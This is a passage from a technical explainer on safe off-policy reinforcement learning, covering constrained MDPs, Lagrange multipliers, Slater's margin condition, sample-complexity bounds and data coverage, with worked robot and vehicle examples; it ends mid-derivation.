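# Off-policy safe reinforcement learning and the assumption of an admissible safe policy

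## What is being learned, from whose data, and what is an admissible safe policy?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience to make sequences of decisions. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm, so that a car, for example, makes good time without leaving the road. Off-policy methods learn from data produced by another decision rule, such as a human driver, an older controller, or an earlier version of the program. The guarantees in this area depend on the assumption that safe behaviour is available. Machine-learning researchers and control theorists mean different things by that assumption, and even within one field it can be weak or very demanding.

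### Learning from another policy's data

In the basic setting of reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). At each step the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi$, which may assign probabilities to several actions in the same state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ for every step of delay.

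A value function predicts that sum. The version that matters most here, the Q-function, gives the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies a recursion:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

Off-policy learning is possible because a learner can use this equation without knowing who chose action $a$. It needs to know where $a$ led from state $s$ and what $\pi$ would do next. A recorded step from a cautious human driver can therefore help evaluate a policy that would drive quite differently, provided the data contain the relevant situations often enough.

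The behaviour policy chose the actions in the data, and the target policy is the one being studied or trained. In on-policy learning they are the same. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes two settings in which they can differ. In classic off-policy learning, each new version of the policy collects some experience and adds it to a replay buffer, a growing store of old and new transitions from which the learner samples. In offline learning, the learner trains on a dataset collected once, possibly by an unknown behaviour policy, and never interacts with the environment during training. "Batch" learning often means the offline case, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the word because it can also describe methods that keep collecting new batches.

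Researchers accept this complication when safety is at stake mostly because data is hard to collect. Levine and colleagues note that collecting experience online is expensive in robotics and education and dangerous in driving and healthcare. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) adds that live interaction can damage the robot. Simulators help only to the extent that they are faithful, and *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) argues that where agents must learn in the real world, the number of interactions a method needs directly determines the cost of collecting data. Replay lets one recorded step serve many updates. Half-trained policies are also poorly suited to controlling a real machine, and on-policy learning puts many of them in charge, one after another.

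When the policy being trained also collects the data, holding it to a safety limit at each update protects the training period too. This protection does not extend to a separate behaviour policy, because a limit on the target policy does not constrain it. Li and colleagues want the same limit to hold during data collection and in later tests, and they note that off-policy methods do not ensure this automatically. Offline training takes no new actions that could hurt anyone, but the learned policy then acts for the first time when it is deployed.

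### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Most safe reinforcement learning states its problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Besides the reward, each step carries a cost $c(s,a)$, a non-negative number that records harm or risk. The learner looks for

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

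where $d$ is the cost limit. Papers vary the bookkeeping. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, add up costs over a fixed number of steps without discounting. Chen and colleagues use a utility $u$ whose expected discounted sum must stay at or above zero; setting $u=(1-\gamma)d-c$ converts the formula above into theirs.

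The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of a unit of cost in units of reward. Suppose an opponent could pick $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible after seeing the policy. Against a policy over the limit, the opponent would raise $\lambda$ without bound and drive $L$ to minus infinity. Against a policy within the limit, the best choice would be $\lambda=0$, or any $\lambda$ at all if the policy sits exactly on the limit, which leaves $L=J_r$. So maximising over policies against this opponent is the original constrained problem.

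In an algorithm, it is more convenient to reverse the order by fixing $\lambda$, finding the best policy for it, and then adjusting $\lambda$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so finding the best policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) relies on a result of Paternain and colleagues (2019) that the duality gap, the difference between the two optimal values, is zero for CMDPs. Reversing the order therefore does not change the optimal value for CMDPs, although it could in general.

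With a replay buffer, the resulting loop runs as follows.

1. The behaviour policy, usually the current policy with some extra randomness, acts in the environment, and the learner stores each transition with its reward and cost.
2. From a random batch of stored transitions, the learner updates a reward critic $Q_r$ and a cost critic $Q_c$, which estimate the future reward and future cost that follow an action.
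3. It adjusts the policy to raise $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$ at the stored states.
4. It adjusts the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\}$, where $\hat J_c$ is the estimated cost of the current policy and $\eta$ a step size.

The multiplier $\lambda$ follows what *CSPO* (2026) describes as the classical scheme, increasing while the cost exceeds the limit and decreasing once the cost falls below it. In the off-policy losses that *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives for this loop, $\hat J_c$ is the cost critic's average over states from the buffer. The constraint concerns the states in which episodes start, so the loop controls a proxy for the constrained quantity.

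Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse by a short aisle where people work or by a longer route. The short aisle earns a reward of 10, but the robot spends 2 seconds in the marked zone around the workers, which incurs a safety cost of 1 per second. The longer route earns 4 and incurs no cost. If the expected cost per run can be at most 1, the best policy takes each route with probability 1/2, for an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1.

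The multiplier now starts at 0 with a step size of 0.8. The penalised reward of the short aisle is $10-2\lambda$, which exceeds the long way's 4 while $\lambda$ is below 3. The robot therefore takes the short aisle and exceeds the limit by 1 each time, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and then 3.2. At 3.2 the robot switches to the long way. Its cost is now 1 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls back to 2.4, the robot returns to the short aisle, and the cycle repeats forever. The average reward over the cycle is 7 and the average cost is 1, as the theory predicts. But the robot never runs the coin-tossing policy, and on every other round it runs a policy with twice the permitted cost.

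Neural-network policies change more gradually than this robot's, but Liu and colleagues describe the same pattern near the cost limit. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier falls, reward dominates the objective, and the policy exceeds the limit again. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) objects more generally that a Lagrangian policy becomes safe only in the limit of long training, with few guarantees about the behaviour policy before then.

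### A cost limit and a safe set

Even after training has converged, a safety engineer may not accept the coin-tossing robot as a solution. It meets its cost limit but enters the zone around the workers on half of its runs. If the robot must never enter that zone, it has to take the long way every time, which lowers its expected reward by 3 units.

This is the difference between a limit on expected cumulative cost and a requirement to stay at every moment inside a safe set, the set of states that the system may occupy. The difference is just as large in standard tests. In the Safe Velocity tasks that Li and colleagues use, a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed threshold, and the limit on expected cost is 5 for an episode of 1,000 steps. A policy satisfies this limit if it speeds for five steps in every episode, or if it speeds for 50 steps in one episode out of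 ten and never in the other nine.

Between these requirements lie several others. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven common formulations, including a cap on total cost that must hold with probability 1 (the coin-tossing robot fails that too, since half its runs cost 2) and a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. They also give the inequality that connects the probability of trouble to its expected amount:

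$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{at least one unsafe step}\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of unsafe steps}\big].$$

A limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore guarantees that the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most one in twenty. A limit of 5 gives no useful bound, since a probability can never exceed 1. A low probability of entering an unsafe state does not guarantee a low expected count either. A policy that does so in one episode in twenty, but then spends 200 steps in unsafe states, has an expected count of 10. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that a suitable choice of cost can enforce a probability bound, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

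*FISAR* (2020) converts a requirement on every step into a limit on cumulative cost by assigning a cost of 1 to each violation, without discounting, and setting the limit to zero. The conversion is exact because the cost cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. However, no policy can have an expected cost below zero, so no policy can satisfy the constraint with a margin. Results that require a margin therefore do not carry over to the every-step requirement through this conversion.

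Staying in the safe set also requires foresight. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes the safe set from the feasible set of a policy, which contains the states from which that policy will remain safe forever. Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car is in the safe set because it has not hit anything, but its stopping distance is $12^2/(2\times 5)=14.4$ metres, so no policy can prevent a crash. Whether a state is feasible can also depend on the policy. If the wall were 20 metres away, the car would be in the feasible set of a policy that brakes at once, but not in that of a policy that waits a second before braking.

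### What "admissible" means in control theory

Control theorists call a policy that one can trust as a starting point "admissible". *Impact of Computation in Integral Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Control* (2024) repeats a standard definition from Vrabie and Lewis (2009). A policy is admissible on a region around a resting point, taken as the origin, if it is continuous, applies no control at the origin, stabilises the system on the region, and has a finite total cost from every starting state there. In control theory, "cost" usually means the quantity that the controller tries to minimise, such as tracking error plus energy, not the safety cost of a CMDP.

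A system with one state variable illustrates the definition. Let $\dot x = x+u$, so that without control the state moves away from zero, and let the cost accumulate at rate $x^2+u^2$. The policy $u=-2x$ gives $\dot x=-x$, so the state decays to zero. The total cost from $x_0$ is $2.5\,x_0^2$, which is finite, and the policy is admissible. The policy $u=-x$ gives $\dot x=0$, so the state stays where it started and the total cost grows without bound. This policy is not admissible, even though the state never grows.

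Admissibility in this sense does not require the system to stay in a safe set. For example, a weak controller might return a cart to the middle of its track at finite total cost in the equations, but only after overshooting the end of the rails, where a real cart would fall off. An admissible safe policy must both settle the system at finite cost and keep it inside the safe set throughout. *Invariantly Admissible Policy Iteration for a Class of Nonlinear Optimal Control Problems* (2014) comes close with its "invariantly admissible" policies, which must keep the system within the region where it began. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) requires an initial controller that is admissible and respects the constraints. In CMDP work, a strictly safe policy, whose expected cost is below the limit by a positive amount, plays the same role, but it may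 still visit bad states from time to time.

### Four assumptions that share a name

When a paper assumes a safe policy, it may mean any of four things, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

The mildest assumption is that a safe policy exists. In a CMDP, this means some policy has $J_c(\pi)\le d$. If every policy exceeds the cost limit by at least some fixed amount, the problem has no solution, and the multiplier in the loop above grows without bound. Control papers make a similar assumption for a similar reason. *Theoretical and Numerical Analysis of Approximate Dynamic Programming with Approximation Errors* (2014) assumes at least one admissible policy in the region it considers, so that the optimal policy cannot have an infinite cost from any starting state there.

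A stronger assumption, Slater's condition, is that some policy is safe with a margin, $J_c(\pi)\le d-\xi$ for some $\xi>0$. The warehouse robot satisfies it with a margin of 1, because the long way has zero expected cost. If the limit were zero, the long way would still be safe, but with no margin. Some algorithms also need the size of the margin. Chen and colleagues assume that their algorithm is given such a number in advance, which is a much stronger assumption than that a margin exists.

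Neither assumption provides a known safe policy that can be run. Liu and colleagues (2021) show why having one matters in problems with finitely many states and actions and unknown dynamics. If the learner knows the expected cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself, their algorithm keeps the accumulated violation below a fixed bound, however many episodes it runs. If the learner also has the policy, a different algorithm avoids violations altogether, with high probability, because it can use the safe policy while its estimates are still crude.

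The same distinction matters in control, where policy iteration normally starts from a safe controller that can be run on the system. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* notes that value iteration, a related method, can generally converge without an admissible initial policy. This is harmless as long as the policies are not run on the real system during the computation. But if each updated policy is run on a system that is unstable without control, an initial policy that fails to stabilise it can cause unsafe behaviour while the first data are being collected.

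The remaining assumption is that a safe policy generated the data. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) assumes a behaviour policy whose trajectories stay within the safe set. This policy need not perform well, but it must be random enough to try different actions within that set. Many offline methods do not assume a safe behaviour policy. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) starts from a dataset of both safe and unsafe trajectories generated by an unknown behaviour policy, and the unsafe ones at least show where the danger is. The particular difficulty of learning from safe data alone is that it has no such examples. If the warehouse robot has only ever taken the long way, its log contains no costs, so the cost of the short aisle cannot be learned from it.

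A safe log is also limited evidence of safety. If 1,000 independent recorded runs contain no violation, that rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a violation rate above about 0.3 per cent. The log also doesn't include the policy that produced it. One can train an imitation, as Lim and colleagues do in one version of their method, but they acknowledge that it may give some probability to states outside the safe data, so they do not treat it as strictly safe to run. Having a strictly safe policy that can be run guarantees that a safe policy exists and that it has a margin. A safe log provides neither a margin nor a controller, though it may provide a large amount of data at no further risk, which the policy alone does not.

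Many authors use the word "admissible" without implying stability or safety. Lim and colleagues use "the set of all admissible policies" to mean every policy the optimiser may consider. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) applies the word to states inside the safe set, and *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies it to actions that a constraint allows.

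The most misleading use concerns occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\nu^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and both reward and cost are weighted sums over it: $J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Not every table of shares can arise from a policy. If $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities, a non-negative table $\nu$ must balance the flow into and out of each state:

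$$\sum_a \nu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a').$$

Chen and colleagues use an unnormalised version of this condition to turn the CMDP into a linear programme. A table that satisfies it is admissible in the sense that some policy produces it. The policy that sends the robot down the short aisle on every run produces such a table, even though its cost is twice the limit.

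## Why must a safe policy exist with room to spare?

A learner can only estimate a policy's expected cost $J_c$ from data. If the safest policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit $d$, a tiny overestimate can make the problem look infeasible. Slater's condition excludes this case by requiring that $J_c(\bar\pi)\le d-\xi$ for some policy $\bar\pi$ and some margin $\xi>0$. The margin $\xi$ affects how large the Lagrange multiplier can get and how much data the learner needs.

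### A ceiling on the multiplier

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use the condition to bound the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches for a fixed $\lambda$. The strictly safe policy is one of the candidates, so

$$D(\lambda)\;\ge\;J_r(\bar\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\bar\pi)-d\big)\;\ge\;J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda\xi.$$

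At $\lambda=\lambda^*$ the left-hand side equals the optimal reward $J_r(\pi^*)$, because the duality gap is zero. Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier on cost is at most the difference in reward between the optimal policy and the strictly safe policy, divided by the strictly safe policy's margin below the cost limit. If the multiplier were any larger, the strictly safe policy's reward plus its weighted margin would exceed the optimal policy's score.

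A problem with one state and one decision illustrates the bound. Action A has reward 1 and cost 1, action B has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.2. A policy that plays A with probability $p$ has reward $p$ and cost $p$, so the best safe policy has $p=0.2$. The learner mixes the actions only if their penalised rewards are equal, which requires $1-\lambda=0$, so $\lambda^*=1$. Always playing B is strictly safe with a margin of 0.2, and it earns 0.2 less reward than the best safe policy. The bound is therefore $0.2/0.2=1$, which equals $\lambda^*$.

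Now let B cost 0.19. The margin shrinks to 0.01 and the optimal policy plays A only 1.2 per cent of the time, but the multiplier barely changes, at $1/0.81\approx 1.23$. The optimal reward isn't known in advance, however, so a learner has to put the largest possible reward gap, here 1, into the numerator, and the ceiling it can compute rises from 5 to 100. The multiplier can in fact be large with a margin this small. If A cost 0.21 instead of 1, the optimal policy would play each action half the time and the multiplier would be $1/(0.21-0.19)=50$. The margin is 0.01 in both cases, so a learner given only the margin has to allow for the larger multiplier.

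The ceiling matters because algorithms restrict the multiplier to an interval $[0,U]$. The multiplier needs some upper limit because the learner maximises $r-\lambda c$, and a large $\lambda$ magnifies every error in the estimated cost. If the limit is too low, however, the reward from violating the constraint exceeds the penalty. In the first version of the example, with $U=0.5$, the penalised reward of A never drops below 0.5, while that of B is 0. The learner therefore plays A every time and incurs five times the permitted cost.

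How far $U$ exceeds $\lambda^*$ also matters. Suppose an algorithm returns a policy $\pi$ whose cost exceeds the limit by $w$, and suppose the analysis of the algorithm guarantees that

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)+U\,w\;\le\;\delta.$$

An unsafe policy can earn more than the safe optimum, but by at most $\lambda^* w$, since otherwise $D(\lambda^*)$ would exceed $J_r(\pi^*)$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $w\le \delta/(U-\lambda^*)$. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a bound of this form, with the reciprocal of the margin in place of $\lambda^*$. Setting $U$ to twice the ceiling is a simple way to keep the denominator large, but it requires knowing the margin. Chen and colleagues cap the sum of their multipliers at $8/\varphi$, where $\varphi=(1-\gamma)\xi$ is the margin on a scale that removes the effect of discounting. This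 is one reason they assume the learner knows $\varphi$.

Without a margin, the formula gives no ceiling for the multiplier, so the algorithm cannot use the condition to set $U$. The optimal multiplier may still be finite. For example, if B's cost is exactly 0.2, every $\lambda$ from 1.25 upwards is optimal. But if B's cost is estimated at 0.201, the estimated problem has no solution, and an uncapped multiplier grows without bound.

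### Tightening the limit, and the price in reward

An algorithm that must return a safe policy can allow for estimation error by solving the problem with limit $d-\kappa$ instead of $d$. The policy it finds is safe as long as its true cost exceeds $d-\kappa$ by no more than $\kappa$.

In the first version of the example, tightening by $\kappa=0.05$ lowers the limit to 0.15. The learner then plays A 15 per cent of the time, and its reward falls from 0.2 to 0.15. When B has a cost of 0.19, the same tightening leaves no feasible policy, even though the original problem had one, because the safest policy has a cost above 0.15. The tightening must therefore be no larger than the margin.

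A mixture of two policies gives the price in general. At the start of each episode, run the strictly safe policy with probability $\kappa/\xi$ and the optimal policy otherwise. The expected cost is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\Big)d+\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\,(d-\xi)\;=\;d-\kappa,$$

so the mixture meets the tightened limit. The best policy under that limit does at least as well as the mixture, and hence

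$$\text{reward lost}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{\xi}\,\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\bar\pi)\big).$$

For rewards between $-1$ and $1$, Chen and colleagues bound the loss by $2\kappa/\varphi$. They set the tightening to $\kappa=5\varphi\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the reward error they accept, so the loss is at most $10\epsilon$ whatever the margin $\varphi$. For the values of $\epsilon$ their theorem covers, the tightening is at most half the margin.

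Tightening the limit slightly can greatly reduce the reward. With the actions that cost 0.21 and 0.19, tightening the limit by 0.005, or 2.5 per cent, cuts the share of A from one half to one quarter and halves the reward.

The margin $\xi$ also determines how much data a careful learner needs. To keep the loss below $\epsilon$, the learner can tighten the constraint by no more than about $\epsilon\xi$ divided by the reward gap, and its cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. If the reward gap can be as large as some fixed maximum, the number of samples must therefore grow as $1/(\epsilon^2\xi^2)$. Reducing the margin from 0.2 to 0.01 then requires 400 times as many samples.

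### Allowing small violations, or none

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could avoid this growth. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that in the worst case none can. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about, which is more than an off-policy learner usually has. They compare two goals, both of which require a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Under relaxed feasibility the returned policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\varepsilon$, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed it at all. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and logarithmic factors left out, the numbers of samples are

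$$\text{relaxed: }\;\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\;\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\xi^2},$$

where $\xi$ is now the largest margin that any policy attains, often called the Slater constant. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint whatever. For the strict figure, Vaswani and colleagues construct problems on which every algorithm needs that many samples.

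Requiring zero violation multiplies the amount of data needed by $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)^2$. Costs per step lie between 0 and 1, so $(1-\gamma)\xi$ is the safest policy's margin as a fraction of the largest possible margin. The multiplier is about 100 when this fraction is one tenth and about 10,000 when it is one hundredth.

The relaxed learner does not require an existing margin because it creates one by loosening the limit by $3\varepsilon/8$ before solving the estimated problem. Any policy that only just met the original limit then has a margin of that size. This gives an upper bound on the multiplier of order $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$, which can be computed without knowing $\xi$. The large bound increases computation, since the number of multiplier updates grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, but it does not increase the amount of data needed.

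The strict learner has no such freedom, and a small error in its cost estimates can make the optimal policy look unsafe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) builds its hard cases from a choice much like the one between costs of 0.19 and 0.21. One option earns nothing and lies a margin $\xi$ inside the constraint, while the other earns 1/2 and lies $\xi$ outside it. The best safe mixture takes each option half the time. If the learner overestimates both costs by a tenth of the margin, it takes the rewarding option 45 per cent of the time. If it underestimates them by the same amount, it takes that option 55 per cent of the time, which is unsafe. An error of a tenth of the margin causes the same five-point shift however small the margin is, so a smaller margin requires proportionally more accurate estimates.

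Ruling out violations also takes more data than allowing small ones when the learner has no simulator and must play whole episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) presents an algorithm that, for episodes of $H$ steps, needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes if small violations are allowed and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ if none are. The algorithm deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration. It tightens the cost limit to compensate in the strict case and loosens the limit in the relaxed case. The zero-violation guarantee applies to the policy it returns at the end.

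Offline results have the same dependence. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper gives a sample size for zero violation without mentioning the margin, because it treats the theorem's factor of $1/\varphi^2$ as a constant. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) studies large problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features. Its sample size also includes a factor of $1/\varphi^2$, even though its main guarantee permits a violation of $\epsilon$. To satisfy the limits exactly, the paper tightens them by $\varphi\epsilon$ and makes a stronger assumption about which policies the data cover.

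### What happens with no margin at all

As the margin goes to zero, the strict sample size goes to infinity. That suggests that no finite dataset is enough when there is no margin, and Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for offline learning. Take any algorithm and any number of samples $N$. They show that there is a CMDP with a single constraint, and a data distribution to go with it, on which the expected violation of the returned policy is at least of order

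$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \sqrt{\frac{S\,C}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}\right\}.$$

Here $C$ limits how poorly the data may match the optimal policy. Each of these problems has a safe policy, but that policy satisfies the safety constraint with no margin.

The construction has no rewards, so the learner's only task is to be safe. The learner passes through a number of decision states, each with two actions. One action leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal probability, and the other is slightly more likely to end badly. Good outcomes count $+1$ towards the constraint and bad ones $-1$, and the expected discounted total must be at least zero. Only the policy that picks the even-odds action in every decision state satisfies this constraint, with an expected total of exactly zero. Picking the other action in any of these states makes the policy unsafe, because no action has better than even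 odds to make up for it.

Whether the learner can find the right actions depends on the size of the bias. Telling a fair coin from one with bias $\varpi$ takes on the order of $1/\varpi^2$ tosses. Chen and colleagues set the bias just below the level detectable from $N$ samples, which scales as $1/\sqrt N$, so any learner gets a constant fraction of the states wrong on average. Each mistake adds to the violation in proportion to the bias, so the violation also shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$.

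The theorem rules out any offline algorithm that guarantees zero violation on every problem that has a safe policy, with or without a margin. It does not describe one system on which every learner fails forever, because the hard problem changes with $N$. Quadrupling the data halves the lower bound. Some problems without a margin are easy, such as one in which the learner already knows that a certain action never incurs any cost.

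Approximate safety remains possible without a margin. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that plays $T$ episodes in an unknown environment. When the costs come from a fixed distribution, both its lost reward and its total violation grow only as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The total violation counts only the excess in episodes that go over the limit, so a very safe episode can't offset a dangerous one. The average excess per episode therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$, the same dependence on the amount of data as in the offline lower bound.

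Their algorithm does this without a multiplier. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated cost and considers only the policies that satisfy the constraint under these optimistic estimates. Every truly safe policy passes this test with high probability, so the learner has a policy to choose even if the only safe one is exactly on the limit. The earlier method they improve on had a bound of $\sqrt T/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is a margin-like quantity, and a weaker bound of $T^{3/4}$ without such a quantity.

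### Is the condition mild?

Ding and colleagues call Slater's condition "mild in practice", reasoning that people usually know a strictly safe policy beforehand. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) also describes it as mild and widely adopted.

For many machines the argument is sound. A warehouse robot can wait at its dock and a parked car can stay parked, both at no safety cost, so the margin equals the full limit. The argument is weaker where doing nothing is dangerous. When a doctor treats a severe infection, every option carries some risk, and the risk of the safest treatment may be close to any limit strict enough to be useful. Limits also tend to follow what is achievable. A regulator who sets one at the level of the best current practice leaves little room below it. If the limit is zero, as it is when an every-step requirement is converted into a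 CMDP, the condition fails.

Ding and colleagues also defend the assumption with a premise stronger than the assumption itself. The assumption requires only that a strictly safe policy exists, not that anyone knows the policy or the size of its margin.

If a policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the multiplier has a finite upper bound, but knowing that such a policy exists doesn't give the bound's value. Many algorithms need a numerical value for the margin to set $U$ and $\kappa$. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate the margin to within a factor of two with a simulator, using about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\xi^2)$ additional samples. This is of no higher order than the number of samples strict feasibility already requires.

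A learner with a fixed dataset can't collect more samples, but it may still be able to certify a margin. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) does this for a model trained on recorded human preferences, where a second measure of quality must stay above a floor. The method estimates a candidate policy's score on that second measure, then subtracts the floor and a bound on the estimation error. A positive result is a valid margin, but a negative result is inconclusive because either the policy or the data could be the cause.

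Certifying a small margin takes a lot of data. Suppose B's cost of 0.19 is an average over runs that each have a cost of either 0 or 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.005, which is still half the margin, takes about 6,000 independent runs of B. A person can therefore run a safe policy for years and still not know whether it has any margin.

A known safe policy can be valuable even with no margin. In the hard problem of Chen and colleagues, a learner given the only safe policy could run it and never violate the constraint. Their theorem applies to learners that have only data, not to methods that can fall back on a known safe policy.

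Hong and Tewari defend the condition differently. They argue that if the problem is known to have a safe policy, loosening the limit slightly makes the condition hold. This creates a margin of known size, but the learner then solves a problem with a different limit, so the argument helps only if the original limit can be changed. It suits an energy budget better than a legal maximum for radiation. The new margin is also deliberately small, and their sample size grows as $1/(\varphi^2\epsilon^2)$, where $\varphi$ is the margin and $\epsilon$ is the target error. If the limit moves by only $\epsilon$, that becomes $1/\epsilon^4$, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires 10,000 times as much data.

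*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the condition holds whenever the policy class is expressive enough to contain a strictly safe policy. A larger neural network can represent more policies, but it cannot create a margin if the environment imposes a high cost on every policy. The inequality in the paper is also not strict: it is $V_c^\pi\le\kappa$, which a policy exactly at the limit $\kappa$ satisfies. For a mixture of finitely many policies, this closes the duality gap because the constraint is linear in the mixing weights, but it does not bound the multiplier.

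Even when a margin is known to exist, a guarantee may be useless if the margin is too small. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, the bounds on total lost reward and total violation after $K$ rounds of deployment are proportional to $K^{3/4}$ divided by the margin. The bounds on the average per round therefore shrink only as $K^{-1/4}$. If the margin halves, the learner needs about 16 times as many rounds for the same average guarantee.

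## What must the data cover?

An offline learner may be unable to identify a safe policy, even one well below the cost limit, because the dataset may contain nothing about it. In the last section's example, action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 0.2. If the data collector always chose A, the dataset would look the same if B also had a cost of 1 and no safe policy existed. More data on A wouldn't help the learner distinguish the two cases.

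How much a dataset must cover depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms need data about only the optimal policy, while others need data about every policy they might try during training, including dangerous ones.

### The problem as a linear programme

Because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums over the occupancy measure $\nu(s,a)$, the table of time shares from the first section, the CMDP becomes a linear programme in $\nu$:

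$$\max_{\nu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,d$$

The table must also satisfy the flow balance in every state, so that some policy can produce it. Dividing each entry of the solution by the total for its state gives the policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$.

If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive entries than constraints. With $S$ states and $I$ cost limits, Chen and colleagues conclude that some optimal policy uses at most $S+I$ state-action pairs. If that policy visits every state, it needs at least one pair for each, so with a single cost limit it chooses randomly between actions in at most one state. The data also need to cover fewer pairs. In a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and one limit, such a policy uses at most 1,001 of the 10,000 pairs.

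### Reweighting the data

The learner can't solve this programme directly because it doesn't know the transition probabilities $P$ in the flow balance. It has recorded transitions, whose state-action pairs follow some distribution $\mu(s,a)$. The trick is to write $\nu(s,a)=w(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$, where the density ratio $w$ measures how much more often the candidate policy uses a pair than the data do. Attach a multiplier $V(s)$ to the flow balance of each state and $\lambda$ to the cost limit. The Lagrangian is then

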